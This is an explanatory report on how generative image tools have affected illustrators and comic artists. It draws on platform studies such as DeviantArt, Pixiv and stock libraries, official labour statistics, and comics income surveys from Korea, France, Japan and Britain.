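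Evidence from DeviantArt, one of the oldest and largest art-sharing sites, suggests that artists post less because they fear their work will be used to train AI, or are at least angry about it. On 11 November 2022 the site added its own image generator, DreamUp, and by default put all its members' pictures into the training data. It reversed the default two days later, after protests, but many artists had already closed their accounts or stopped posting. Lin (2024), in *Hiding From Generative AI*, compared 4,388 digital artists with 559 who make physical things such as jewellery, dolls and woodwork. Nobody in either group used AI, and DeviantArt had featured work by all of them before 2021. After DreamUp arrived, the digital artists posted 21% fewer works than if they had followed the craft artists' trend.

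An ordinary regression on the same data gives a fall of 12%, which could be due to chance. The craft artists also posted slightly more after November 2022, which accounts for some of the gap. The 21% figure is therefore less certain, although Lin's other versions all show falls of between 10% and 19%.

Lin then looked at 1,467 of the artists who also had professional accounts on Instagram. The digital artists in this group cut their posts on DeviantArt by 24%, but their Instagram posts fell by only 6%, which was not statistically significant, so they were evidently still making pictures. Generated pictures could take their viewers on Instagram too, and an AI company could collect their work from there. They therefore seem to have been reacting to DeviantArt itself, which had just volunteered their work for training.

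Lin also found no clear drop in views per picture, unlike the drop in bookmarks on Pixiv. But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out competition, since views could have fallen by nearly a quarter without the study detecting it.

A stock photography site provided a clearer test when it released 25,000 of its users' photographs for AI research. According to Lin's summary, Peukert and colleagues found that the photographers whose work was included cut their uploads by 40% and were more likely to leave. The site's other photographers faced the same competition from generated images, so competition can't easily explain the difference.

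Artists began to withdraw from the stock library that Goldberg and Lam studied before many generated images had arrived. In the six months between December 2022, when the library announced its policy on generated images, and the policy taking full effect, the number of artists uploading images made without AI fell 16%, and their uploads fell 14%. People complained about the policy on the site's forums, and one asked "how can we compete?", but Goldberg and Lam found nobody there announcing that they were quitting. These artists were reacting to competition they expected, rather than to lost sales or worries about training.

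The Chinese site Lofter launched an image generator, while another Chinese site, Graffiti Kingdom, banned generated pictures. *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* reports that artists became less active on Lofter and more active on Graffiti Kingdom. An early study of the Lofter launch by Huang, Fu and Ghose, which Lin summarises, estimated that posts fell by 40% to 50%, and the fall continued after Lofter removed the generator.

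A ban on one site doesn't stop people generating pictures elsewhere. The researchers conclude that artists took the policies as a sign of how much the site valued human work. In their posts, the artists who objected worried mainly about being replaced, the poor quality of generated pictures and copyright. The rise on Graffiti Kingdom may also include pictures that artists would otherwise have posted on another site. If so, the two results show artists moving their work between sites more than producing less.

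| Site | What changed | Effect on artists who didn't use AI | More likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock library | It admitted generated images | 15% to 20% fewer new images | Competition, actual and expected |
| Pixiv | NovelAI launched | 10.1% fewer posts | Competition for viewers |
| DeviantArt | It added a generator and used members' work for training | 21% fewer posts, though perhaps 12% | Training |
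| Lofter | It added a generator | Fewer posts, 40% to 50% in an early study | The site's attitude to AI |
| Graffiti Kingdom | It banned generated pictures | More activity | The site's attitude to AI |

### Artists who use the generators

Artists who adopt image generators post more work. On DeviantArt, Lin found that established digital artists who adopted AI published 55% to 60% more works after DreamUp arrived. Zhou and Lee (*PNAS Nexus*, 2024) also found higher output among adopters. Goldberg and Lam cite their study as evidence that quality rose too, while Kim and colleagues cite it as evidence that the pictures became less novel overall.

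This doesn't contradict the falls among artists who don't use AI, because the studies measure different people. The number of adopters also depends on how a study defines them. Lin counted anyone with at least one work tagged as AI, which was 11% of the sample, while Kim and colleagues counted only artists with a majority of generated posts. An illustrator who generates a rough background and paints over it would probably not count as an adopter in either study unless she disclosed it.

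Adopters might have raised their output even without AI. Lin matched them with craft artists by country, gender and age, but had only 99 suitable matches for 499 adopters, and none of those characteristics measures ambition. On Pixiv, the established artists who switched to AI were already posting more often than others before the launch.

Higher output also doesn't mean higher income. Suppose an artist on the stock library raises her output by 55%, as the DeviantArt adopters did, and each picture sells a third less often. Her total sales would rise by only about 4%. On DeviantArt, the newcomers who posted hundreds of generated works a month got fewer downloads per work than artists who had joined earlier.

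### From bookmarks to money

Illustrators on Pixiv earn money when viewers like their work enough to pay for more of it, but views alone earn them nothing. Viewers can, for example, take out a monthly subscription on Patreon or on Fanbox, a service linked to Pixiv. They can also commission specific drawings, through Pixiv's own request service or an outside one such as Skeb, or buy an illustrator's self-published books from a shop. Pixiv keeps 10% of the payments for subscriptions and requests that it handles.

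Because of these extra steps, income can take a long time to follow attention. Suppose an illustrator has 300 subscribers paying ¥500 a month, which leaves her ¥135,000 after Pixiv's commission. Each month 5% of them cancel, and her new pictures bring in 15 others. Then her bookmarks fall by 30%, and new subscribers fall in proportion, to an average of 10.5 a month. Six months later she has about 276 subscribers and has lost 8% of her income. After two years she has about 236, a loss of 21%, and the number would eventually settle at 210. A study that covered only the first six months would correctly find a large fall in attention and a small one in income.

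The real link is probably looser than that. An illustrator may lose very little if the people who stop bookmarking her pictures are casual browsers who would never have subscribed, or if most of her audience is elsewhere. She may lose more than this example implies if the viewers who leave used to pay for pictures of one particular character and can now generate as many as they like.

Most illustrators on Pixiv had little income there to lose. Only 2.3% of the established ones linked to a selling site in at least half their posts. Others will have sold work without advertising it so often, but a fall in bookmarks disappoints a hobbyist with no customers without reducing their income.

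People who used generators tried to sell their work more often. Wei and Tyson found that before May 2023, 16.4% of generated posts on Pixiv linked to Fanbox, compared with 5% of human ones, so both groups were competing for subscribers as well as viewers. In May 2023 Fanbox banned generated pictures after complaints from human artists, and Pixiv tightened its own rules. Weekly uploads to Pixiv then dropped by about 10%. Human posts fell too, as some artists left in protest at how the site had handled AI.

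None of these studies of picture-sharing sites reports what artists earned. The closest evidence is Lin's data on the prices that 252 DeviantArt artists charged for high-resolution downloads, which didn't clearly change after DreamUp arrived. Lin notes that downloads of these pictures can be counted as sales, but doesn't estimate how those sales changed.

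## Why do national statistics show no collapse in artists' earnings?

National statistics record what people earn, unlike bookmarks or job adverts. Researchers using data up to 2024 found no general fall in American artists' pay after generative AI arrived. But these statistics are a poor guide to illustrators' pay, because some leave out freelancers and others group illustrators with people who do very different work. The latest official figures, for May 2025, are also worse than the ones those researchers used.

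### Ranking artists by exposure to AI

*The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2025; published in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* in 2026) uses two US government surveys covering 2017 to 2024. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of employers leaves out the self-employed, but the American Community Survey includes them because it asks households.

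In *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, an article for the polling company Gallup, Makridis compares artistic occupations with one another, ranking them by an index of exposure to language models such as ChatGPT. Music directors and composers score about 0.70, special effects artists and animators 0.54, art directors about 0.50, actors 0.18 and dancers 0.04.

He then ran an event study, which is difference-in-differences with a separate estimate for each year. Each estimate measures how far the gap between more and less exposed occupations has moved since a base year. If the occupations were moving together before ChatGPT, the early estimates should be near zero, and any effect of AI should appear in 2023 and 2024. For example, if the 2024 earnings estimate were −0.10, animators' earnings would have fallen about 5% relative to dancers', because animators' exposure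 score is half a point higher.

Makridis's estimates of AI's effect on earnings are close to zero. In the employer survey they are slightly positive, but too imprecise to distinguish from no effect. In the household survey, artists more exposed to AI earned modestly more in 2023, but part of that gain faded in 2024. Some versions of the analysis show weaker job growth in 2023 for the more exposed occupations, and others don't.

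Small positive estimates also appear outside the arts. In *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025) compared occupations across the economy and found that earnings rose in the highly exposed ones after ChatGPT's release.

Hours changed more clearly than earnings. Artists in the more exposed occupations worked longer from 2022 and still did in 2024. If someone works 5% more hours for the same income, their hourly pay falls by nearly 5%. Makridis suggests that artists may be spending the extra time on more drafts and experiments. The longer hours could also come from second jobs, because the household survey records a person's main occupation but counts their hours and earnings from every job. An illustrator who lost commissions and took evening shifts in a shop would report longer hours and about the same income. Neither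 explanation accounts for the start of the rise in 2022, because OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until 30 November that year.

### What an exposure index leaves out

ChatGPT couldn't draw when it came out, so a score for exposure to language models is a poor substitute for one for exposure to image generators. Illustrators would rank near the top for exposure to image generators, and composers near the bottom. The estimate depends mostly on the occupations with the highest and lowest scores. If illustrators have a middling score for language models, their earnings could fall a long way without changing the estimate much.

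The least exposed occupations are also an awkward comparison group, because dancers and actors lost most of their work when theatres closed in 2020 and were still recovering in 2022 and 2023. Their recovery would make job growth among composers and animators look weaker by comparison even if AI had no effect.

A more basic problem is that these indexes score what AI can do within a worker's own job. In *The Art in Artificial Intelligence*, Vu and Laghaei (2026) applied one to the roughly 690,000 people who worked in Canada's creative industries in 2021. They also scored each occupation for complementarity, or how likely AI is to assist the worker instead of taking over part of the work. They found that 36% of creative workers were in occupations with high exposure and low complementarity, compared with 29% of all Canadian workers.

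That is a fairly small difference, and the creative total includes programmers and web developers. But Vu and Laghaei expect most of the harm to come from people outside the creative sector who make their own pictures. They will often accept a mediocre picture if mistakes matter little and the saving is large. An illustrator's score would be the same whether or not her clients used Midjourney.

Makridis's evidence on how artists use AI has the same limit. In Gallup's surveys of employees, about one in four artists used AI frequently, compared with one in five workers overall, mostly to generate ideas and automate small tasks. This helps explain why AI might not have hurt these artists in their own work, but it isn't evidence about commissions they never received.

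### Official pay and job counts

The US government counts illustrators in a category called "fine artists, including painters, sculptors, and illustrators". Adobe's *The Economic State of Creative Professions* (2026) compiles the official payroll figures for this and eight other occupations up to May 2025, the latest month available.

| Occupation | Payroll jobs, May 2025 | Median pay | Change in real median pay since 2015 |
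|---|---|---|---|
| Fine artists, including illustrators | 11,220 | $55,490 | −12.1% |
| Graphic designers | 197,830 | $62,960 | −1.2% |
| Art directors | 53,070 | $114,850 | −5.8% |
| Special effects artists and animators | 19,970 | $102,030 | +17.4% |

Fine artists' real pay fell more than that of any other occupation in the compilation, and most of the fall happened in the last year. In May 2024 their median was $60,560, only about 1.5% below the 2015 level after inflation. By May 2025 it had fallen 8.4% before inflation, or nearly 11% after it. Makridis's data stop before this drop.

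One year's drop may not mean much, though. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* gives a standard error of 7.1% for fine artists' mean wage, so chance alone can move the figure by several per cent. Each May's figures also combine six rounds of employer responses collected over three years, and four of those rounds are reused the next year. For the average to drop 8.4%, the two new rounds would have to be roughly 25% lower than the two they replaced. That could reflect a change in which workplaces answered as much as a change in what artists earn. The median for the wider group of craft and fine artists, which the Bureau put at $56,260 in May 2024, fell by less than 2%.

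The number of salaried fine artists has hardly changed in twenty years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2005* gives 10,390 payroll jobs, against 10,910 in 2023 and 11,220 in 2025. The 2023 count has a standard error of 8.2%, so the true number was probably between 9,200 and 12,700. Median pay in 2005 was $41,280, or about $68,000 at 2025 prices, so salaried artists have lost about 18% of their buying power since then. Stock libraries, freelance sites and cheap tablets all spread over that period without much effect on the headcount. Image generators may have just as little effect on it.

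Few of these salaried artists do what most people would call illustration. In 2023, newspaper, magazine and book publishers together employed 170 of them, while amusement parks and arcades employed 430. The pay range is correspondingly wide. O*NET OnLine's *National Wages 27-1013.00* reports that a tenth of the category's workers earn $31,630 or less and a tenth earn $144,210 or more.

There is no official count of concept artists, who design the characters and settings of a game or film before production. The closest figures are the 690 fine artists who worked at software publishers (including games companies) in 2023 and the 540 in film and video. Other concept artists are probably counted as animators, whose pay has risen much faster than inflation.

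Estimates are more reliable for graphic designers, who are more numerous. Their payroll jobs fell 7.7% in the year to May 2025, from 214,260 to 197,830, while their median wage rose 2.7%, about as much as prices. If all the lost jobs had been in the lower-paid half, the median would have risen to what a designer at the 54th percentile earned before, even if nobody had received a raise.

Adobe suggests that something similar happened to film and video editors, whose jobs fell 11.3% while their median pay rose 6.3%.

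Household data for a year earlier looked better for graphic designers. Data USA's *Graphic designers*, which uses the American Community Survey, counts 261,527 in 2018 and 278,467 in 2024. It gives the increase as 6.48% a year, but that is the growth over all six years, or about 1% a year. These counts include freelancers, so some designers who lost salaried jobs may still be counted.

European data are less useful for this question. Laliotis and Makridis, in *La Bohème*, used labour force surveys from 2009 to 2023 and found that artists ranked about 0.46 of a decile below other salaried workers, or nearly five places lower in a ranking of 100. They were studying cultural policy and did not test for an effect of AI.

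The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics expects image generators to eliminate some illustrators' jobs, but not many. It projects that the number of fine artists, including the self-employed, will fall 3%, from 28,900 in 2025 to 28,000 in 2035, partly because of competition from generated illustrations. Its previous projection, for 2024 to 2034, was a fall of 1.2%.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) assumes that technology will progress at its historical pace and adjusts for AI only where there is convincing evidence of a change. The Bureau warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advances much faster. The 3% forecast is therefore weak evidence that the eventual loss will be small.

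### Publishing, film and job adverts

*AI Skill Demand and Employment Stratification in Copyright-Intensive Information Industries* (Palmedo, Lutes and Safner, 2026) compares employment in American film, music, publishing and broadcasting companies with employment in all other industries. Between the end of 2022 and the end of 2024, it fell 6.0% in the first group and grew 3.9% on average in the second. Before generative AI arrived, employment in the two groups had moved in parallel.

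The researchers don't claim that AI caused it, and there are other possible causes. Strikes by Hollywood writers and actors shut down much of American film and television production for months in 2023. The publishing category includes software companies, many of which laid people off after hiring heavily during the pandemic. The figures also cover all employees, including accountants and editors. They leave out freelancers, independent artists and specialised design firms, so most illustrators aren't counted.

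Palmedo and colleagues also found that employment among college graduates was higher in cities where employers advertised more jobs requiring AI skills, although this link weakened after 2022. For workers aged 22 to 24 the link was negative, and it became more so after generative AI arrived, which fits other evidence that junior hiring has fallen. Palmedo and colleagues cite Makridis as finding "employment reductions" among the most exposed artists, but his own account is milder, with slower growth in some versions of the analysis.

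Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) reports that US job postings for creative professionals rose 8% between September 2025 and April 2026, from about 10,500 to 11,300, and concludes that AI is redistributing creative work instead of replacing creative workers. Adobe sells Photoshop, a stock library and an image generator, so it benefits if artists and their employers believe this conclusion.

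The comparison between the September and April adverts is weak because they came from different sources. The September adverts came from the job site Indeed and the portfolio sites Behance, which Adobe owns, and Dribbble. Indeed then changed its policy, and Adobe took the April adverts from another supplier, Revelio Labs. Counts from two suppliers are likely to differ by 8% even when the market hasn't changed. Employers may also advertise more in April than in September.

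Job adverts also don't show how many people were hired, as Adobe acknowledges, and a magazine that wants one drawing rarely advertises for it. Some creatives in Adobe's research said they were getting fewer commissions for social media images because clients now generated the pictures themselves. A designer could lose that sort of work while companies were advertising more full-time posts.

### How losses can disappear from the averages

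Economists who find no losses are mostly studying different artists from the ones who report them. The employer survey counts 11,220 salaried fine artists, about four in ten of the 28,900 in the projections, which include the self-employed. Among freelancers on Upwork, Hui and colleagues did find lower earnings for designers and artists after image generators came out.

The household survey includes freelancers, but it puts fine artists under one code with art directors, animators and craft artists. In the government's 2024 base figures, which also include the self-employed, there were 135,000 art directors, 57,100 animators and 26,500 fine artists. Fine artists are about a ninth of the group and earn about half as much as art directors, so if every painter, sculptor and illustrator had lost half their income, the group's average would have fallen by less than 6%. A 15% loss among illustrators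 alone would be far too small to notice in that average.

People who give up illustration also drop out of the national averages, because both surveys count an illustrator who becomes a teacher as a teacher. Many people who draw part-time are missing too. The household survey counts a comic artist who spends most of the week working in a café as a café worker, even if comics used to pay half the rent.

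The employer survey is also slow to show changes because it combines six rounds of answers. Only one round in the May 2023 figures came after ChatGPT's release, and only three in the May 2024 figures did. If artists' pay had suddenly fallen 10% at the end of 2022, the May 2023 average would have dropped by less than 2%. Most surveys that report heavy losses are also more recent than Makridis's data. Many of them are British, while he studied Americans, and the two markets may have changed at different speeds.

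### Could the surveys be overstating the harm?

Unlike a trade body, the Census Bureau can pick addresses at random for its household survey and legally require people to answer, so artists with a grievance are no more likely to be in it than anyone else. If generative AI had cut incomes across the arts by 2024, incomes should have fallen in the more exposed occupations. Makridis found no such fall, which is better evidence about artists in general than the opinions of a few hundred people who chose to answer a survey.

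Trade surveys ask about work lost to AI but seldom about new clients. Income from new clients can offset income lost to AI, so average earnings can stay flat even if many artists lose work.

Graphic designers offer a partial test, because there are enough of them for the official figures to be fairly precise. Just over half of the artists who answered the survey by Jiang and colleagues, which included designers, said that AI had reduced their income. Yet median pay for salaried designers roughly kept up with inflation in the year to May 2025. Either the survey attracted designers who had done worse than most, or the losses were falling mainly on freelancers and people who no longer had a job. The loss of 16,430 salaried design jobs that year gives some support to the second explanation. But companies were also cutting marketing budgets and moving work abroad, and nobody has yet measured how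 many of those jobs were lost because of AI.

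## Have comic artists been affected differently from illustrators?

In 2022 comic artists had some protection from image generators that illustrators lacked. The programs couldn't reliably draw the same character twice, which is a serious problem for a comic but rarely matters for a book cover. After NovelAI's launch, illustrators' uploads to Pixiv fell by about a tenth relative to comic artists'. That protection has since weakened, and about as many British comics creators as illustrators now report losing work. Comic artists' incomes are harder to track because the ways publishers and websites pay them vary widely by country.

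### How comics pay in different countries

American and British publishers mostly pay comic artists a page rate or an advance. On a monthly American comic, the penciller, inker and colourist usually each have their own rate, so a program that colours pages threatens only the colourist's fee. A cartoonist who does everything on a graphic novel could use the same program to finish sooner for the same advance.

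Some creators skip publishers and fund their books through crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter, where readers pay before the book exists. Suppose a cartoonist raises £10,000 and pays £900 in fees, £3,000 for printing and £2,500 for postage, leaving her £3,600. If postage rises by £1,000, her pay falls by 28%. The Beat notes that some British creators now find crowdfunding harder because postage has risen.

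In France and French-speaking Belgium, publishers usually pay an advance against royalties on an album. *10e Barometre AuteursEditeurs* (2025), a survey of French authors, found that the median royalty rate in comics authors' latest contracts was 8% of the price. At that rate, an album priced at €16 before tax earns its authors €1.28 a copy, so if they received a €16,000 advance, they get no further royalties until the album has sold 12,500 copies. CNLJ, the French national centre for children's literature, reported in about 2014 that many authors earned nothing beyond the advance and that publishers had cut some advances by 20% for the same kind of album. A cut of that size reduces pay for the album by 20% for authors who earn only the advance.

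The writer and the artist often share the royalty, but drawing an album takes much longer than writing one. A writer can work on several albums at once with different artists, while most artists can draw only one at a time. A government reply published by the Assemblée nationale, France's lower house of parliament, describes artists and colourists as noticeably worse off than scriptwriters.

Japanese magazines pay a page rate, which the artist typically uses to hire assistants who draw backgrounds and fill in black areas. The profit comes later, if the publisher collects the chapters into books. An artist who drew 80 pages a month at ¥12,000 each would earn ¥960,000. If she paid two assistants ¥250,000 each, she would keep ¥460,000 before other costs. If software let her manage with one assistant, she would keep ¥710,000, or 54% more, and the other assistant would lose a job. A survey of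 only the artists named on the cover would record her gain but not the assistant's loss.

South Korea's main form of comic is the webtoon, a long vertical strip read on phones, usually in full colour with a new episode every week. Readers pay small sums for episodes through a platform such as Naver Webtoon, which shares the money with the artist or studio that made the strip. Platforms often also pay a guaranteed monthly advance, which they deduct from the artist's later share.

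In an interview with the Korean business newspaper 이데일리, *일본은 인세 10%, 한국은 최대 70%"…만화 강국도 놀란 K-웹툰의 힘* (2026), the comics creator Yang Se-jun said that Japanese print royalties are usually about 10%, while Korean platforms offer artists contracts with up to 70%. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because a Japanese publisher also pays for printing and has already paid for the pages, while a webtoon artist may have to pay assistants out of her share.

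Many Korean artists get much less than 70%. 정 (2026), *사실 수수료가 얼마인지 몰라요"···웹툰·웹소설 작가들이 말하는 현실* ("Honestly, I don't know how much the fee is..."), reports that the main platforms keep 30% to 50% of sales in Korea and up to 90% of webtoon sales abroad. Some artists also give a share of what's left to a production company. At a 40% cut, ₩10 million of Korean sales leaves ₩6 million. At a 90% cut, the artist would need ₩60 million of foreign sales to get the same amount. A platform that expands abroad can therefore report much higher sales without its artists earning much more.

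Artists who spoke to 정 also complained that they couldn't properly check how platforms calculated their payments. But another reporter with the same surname, 정 (2026), wrote in *韓 만화상 '오늘의 우리만화' 5편 모두 네이버웹툰⋯"창작 생태계 지원 결실* that 111 artists with direct Naver Webtoon contracts gave the platform 88.9 out of 100 for the openness and reliability of its contracts and payments, and 81.4 for how it generates and shares revenue. Artists with direct contracts have no production company between them and the platform, and those still working for Naver are more likely to be happy with it. Neither source is strong evidence about the average artist.

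### Higher sales and lower incomes

The Korean government surveys both webtoon companies and webtoon artists, so Korea is the best place to compare the two. The figures in this table come from Kim's *Last Year, Domestic Webtoon Industry Revenue Reached 640 Billion KRW* (2020), The Korea Times' *Incomes of creators decline despite rise in annual K-webtoon sales* (2024) and Asia Economy's *K-Webtoon Sales Surpass 2 Trillion Won... Active Exports to Japan*.

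| Year | Industry sales | Artists' income | Kind of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | ₩0.64 trillion | ₩48.4 million | Mean |
| 2021 | ₩1.57 trillion | ₩118.7 million | Mean, artists who had published in the past year |
| 2022 | ₩1.83 trillion | ₩98.4 million | Mean, artists who had published in the past year |
| 2023 | ₩2.19 trillion | ₩38 million | Median, artists serialised all year |

Between 2021 and 2022, sales rose 16.8% but artists' mean income fell 17%. The survey's explanation was stronger competition and a drop in reading after the pandemic. Image generators can't have caused much of the fall in income, since NovelAI's image generator only launched in October 2022.

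All of that year's growth came from the platforms. Their sales rose 36.8%, which means that sales at the other companies, mostly studios and agencies, fell by about 6%. In 2023 both groups grew, the platforms by 25% and the others by about 11%.

Most of the 61% drop in the last row, from ₩98.4 million to ₩38 million, comes from the change from a mean to a median, since a few webtoon artists earn very large sums, which raise the mean. Asia Economy's comparison of the ₩38 million with the median income of a four-person household, ₩64.8 million, also exaggerates the problem, because many such households have two earners.

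Artists worked 10.1 hours a day on 5.9 days a week in 2023, up from 9.5 hours on 5.8 days. An artist with the median income who worked those hours all year earned about ₩12,300 an hour, 27% more than the minimum wage of ₩9,620. An artist who paid an assistant out of that income could easily have earned less than the minimum wage.

South Korean webtoon sales grew by only 4.4% in 2024, to ₩2.29 trillion, according to Asia Economy's *K-Webtoon Revenue Surpasses 2 Trillion Won for Second Year* (2025). The government agency behind the survey changed its method that year and advised caution when comparing the figure with the previous year's. It left the artists' results for a later report.

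French surveys show a similar gap between sales and pay. The États Généraux de la Bande Dessinée, a project in which comics authors and researchers study the profession, reported in its *enquête auteurs 2016* (2016) that 53% of respondents had earned less than the minimum wage in 2014 and 36% were below the poverty line. Among women, the shares were 67% and 50%. Nearly 1,200 authors answered a second survey in September 2025, according to *lettre aux auteurs no. 199 du 16 avril 2026* (2026), a newsletter from the Cité internationale de la bande dessinée et de l'image, the French national comics centre. The centre describes the sample as very representative.

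SAIF (2026), which collects copyright fees for French visual artists, summarises the new results as showing that more than half of authors earn less than the minimum wage, a third are below the poverty line, and incomes have fallen 20% in ten years. It is unclear whether the 20% is adjusted for inflation. If it isn't, the real fall would be about a third, because French prices rose by about a fifth over that decade.

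The share of authors below the poverty line barely changed between the two surveys, which is odd if incomes fell by a fifth. The biggest losses may have been among better-paid authors, or the second survey may have reached a slightly different group. SAIF blames publishers for publishing so many books that each sells fewer copies, and for leaving authors to promote their books unpaid. It mentions generative AI as an added threat.

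British comics sales reached a record in 2025, but most creators who answered the UK survey reported low pay. The New Publishing Standard, a publishing news and opinion site, objects that the survey has no question about whether respondents' work finds readers. That is a fair criticism, since a cartoonist may earn little simply because few people want her book. The British sales total also includes translated manga and American children's series, so British artists can earn almost nothing even in a very good year for sales.

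An earlier British survey, The Audience Agency's *Comics Creators Research Report* (2020), had 623 respondents in April and May 2020, and the later one had 689 in autumn 2025. Between the two surveys, the share of respondents receiving state benefits rose from 9% to 13%, slightly more than chance would usually produce, and the share earning something from self-published print rose from 50% to 57%.

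The two surveys' figures on income from outside comics aren't directly comparable. According to the British Council's *Comics in crisis*, 87% of creators relied on at least one source of income outside comics in 2020. In 2025, 72% relied on employment outside comics. The 2025 figure leaves out income such as a partner's wages or state benefits, so the lower percentage doesn't mean that more people were living from comics.

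About 27% of the British survey respondents who wanted a career in comics earn most of their income from comics, based on The Beat's count of 144 such earners and 529 career-minded respondents. The widely repeated figure of one in five, which downthetubes gives for this group, seems to be wrong. It matches the share of all 689 respondents, who include hobbyists.

### What digital drawing changed

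Before digital drawing, manga artists made grey areas with screentone, a sticky film printed with tiny dots. They paid for every sheet, cut it to shape with a knife and rubbed it onto the page. In Clip Studio Paint, they can fill a selected area with dots in a second or two and change it later. They can also undo a spoiled ink line instead of painting over it in white. Colourists work on a separate layer, so their changes don't affect the line art.

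Manga assistants used to work in the artist's studio, but with layers and file sharing, an assistant in another city can now draw the backgrounds and send the file back. This gives artists more assistants to choose from and gives assistants more competitors, much as email gave illustrators more competitors. Surveys mostly leave out assistants' pay, so it's hard to say whether it fell.

In webtoons, the time saved seems to have gone into more elaborate pictures. A weekly episode may have sixty or more full-colour panels, which would be nearly impossible for a small team working in paint. Asia Economy's *The Dark Side of Rapid Growth* reports that producing a webtoon used to take six months to a year and now takes one to two years. One studio head said even basic stages need more people than before, and readers expect more. Labour and outsourcing make up about 90% of the cost.

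Faster tools didn't bring a steady rise in the number of series. The number of new webtoons in Korea fell 27% in 2019, from 2,853 to 2,076, while sales grew 37%. *Webtoon Market in Korea Slows Sharply in 1st Half of 2025* (Cho, 2025) uses a different count and reports 8,123 registered webtoons in the first half of 2025, down 17.9% from a year earlier. Several smaller platforms had closed.

The opposite happened at the stock library, where the number of new images more than doubled after it admitted generated ones. Anyone could upload to the library for almost nothing, whereas a webtoon platform usually chooses the series it pays for, and each series needs a team for a year or more.

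The same costs explain why Korean studios find image generators attractive. If labour is 90% of the budget and a generator replaces a third of that labour, the studio saves 30% of its budget. In the 2023 survey, 41.2% of webtoon businesses and 36.1% of artists intended to use AI. Most of the people whose work AI would replace are assistants, background artists and colourists, and the studio decides whether to share any of the saving.

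### Can a generator draw the same character twice?

A generator such as NovelAI's starts each picture from random noise and gradually turns it into something that fits the description. "A girl with short red hair and a green coat" fits thousands of girls, so each run produces a new one, with a different nose and different buttons on the coat. Kim and colleagues say this randomness is why generated pictures were so much rarer among Pixiv's comics than among its illustrations in 2022.

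Some people made comics with generators anyway. In 2023 the Japanese publisher Shinchosha released *Cyberpunk: Peach John*, a manga of over 100 pages that a writer calling himself Rootport made with Midjourney in about six weeks. He gave his characters distinctive features, such as pink hair, so that readers could recognise them when their faces changed between images.

Users then found better ways to keep a character consistent. They could train a small add-on file on about twenty pictures of a character to teach the generator its face and costume, which suited artists who had already drawn the character many times. In March 2024 Midjourney began to accept a reference picture of a character. OpenAI's image feature for GPT-4o, released in March 2025, could redraw an uploaded picture in a new scene or style, and that August Google advertised character consistency as a main feature of its new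 image model.

These models have removed most of the obstacle for short sequences. The effect on a comic is larger than it may sound, because errors add up over many panels. Suppose a comic has 24 pages of six panels, or 144 panels in all:

| Chance that the character looks right in a panel | Chance that a whole page is right | Panels to fix in the issue |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 58 |
| 95% | 74% | 7 |
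| 99% | 94% | 1 or 2 |

If an image generator got 95% of a comic's panels right, an artist could repair the rest in a day or two, but at 60% it would probably be quicker to draw the comic by hand. These percentages are only illustrative. A long book with a dozen characters who change clothes and grow older is a harder test than the short demonstrations that AI companies publish. Someone also has to decide what each panel shows and how the reader's eye moves down the page.

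Comic artists were a reasonable comparison group for Kim and colleagues only because generators were bad at comics at the time. The result covers the six months after October 2022 and is weak evidence of how comic artists are doing now.

### Covers, colouring and backgrounds

Cover artists have faced the same competition as illustrators since 2022, because a cover is a single picture and the consistency problem never protected them. In 2024 DC Comics, the publisher of Superman, withdrew several alternative covers after readers accused the artist of using AI. DC's president, Jim Lee, promised in October 2025 that the company would not support AI-generated stories or artwork while he was in charge. His promise protects artists who work for DC but doesn't bind smaller publishers and self-publishers, who have less money for covers.

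Colourists and background artists have also been exposed to automation for longer than pencillers. A program that only adds colour can't change a character's face much, because the line art already fixes it, and most readers won't notice if a street in the background differs slightly between panels.

It is hard to tell from outside how a comic studio has used AI. In South Korea in 2023, readers gave very low ratings to a new Naver series, *The Knight King Who Returned with a God*, because they thought an image generator had drawn it. The studio replied that people had drawn the strip and that it had used AI only to correct the finished pictures. If so, the artists who drew it would have kept their jobs, though someone else might previously have been paid to make the corrections.

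Copyright gives American publishers another reason to be cautious about image generators. In 2023 the US Copyright Office ruled that copyright in *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic with pictures from Midjourney, covered the text and the arrangement of the pictures but not the individual pictures. A publisher that makes much of its money by licensing characters for films and toys therefore has good reason to want a human to draw them.

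In May 2026, people accused the council of San Martín de la Vega, a Spanish town, of using AI to copy the comic artist Paco Roca's art for a book fair poster, according to the Brazilian comics site Fora do Plástico. Posters like this are small commissions that might otherwise go to local illustrators or comic artists.

Some artists welcome the generators. At a Korea Cartoonists Association forum in March 2026, the webtoon artist Choi Jin-kyu said that AI speeds up production and lets creators "focus on the essence of storytelling" (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Generative AI draws positive praise at KCA forum*, 2026). He had built his own webtoon production tool with AI coding software and uses it in his work (Anime News Network, 2026). The association held the forum to counter what it called vague fears about the technology, so it probably didn't choose the speakers at random.

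Asia Economy's *The Era of 20% AI Adoption... K-Content Production Methods Begin to Change* (2025) reports that more than 20% of businesses across the whole Korean content industry, including music, games and film, used generative AI in 2025. In the UK survey, only 4% of comics creators said they used it to make comics. The difference is probably partly because the Korean figure covers companies and the British one mostly covers individuals. Some British artists may also have been reluctant to admit using AI in a survey partly run by two organisations that campaign on the issue.

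### Comic artists' income since 2022

A January 2024 discussion among 100 people from the UK comics world concluded that AI illustration was "already robbing artists of opportunities" (The Bookseller, *Comics community concerned about impact of AI on illustrator income*, 2024). Comic artists in the Association of Illustrators' 2026 survey had lost jobs to AI, but had also found work redrawing or refining generated art (Corrêa de Brito, *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho*, 2026).

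UK comics creators who wanted a career in comics were about as likely as the illustrators in that survey to believe or know that they had lost work or income to generative AI. The share was 46% among illustrators and 36% among all 689 comics creators, but 159 of the comics creators were hobbyists or had other careers, and most of them had little comics income to lose. If all of the roughly 248 people behind the 36% were among the 529 who wanted a career in comics, the share in that group would be 47%. The real share is likely a little lower, because some of the 159 had probably lost other work to AI.

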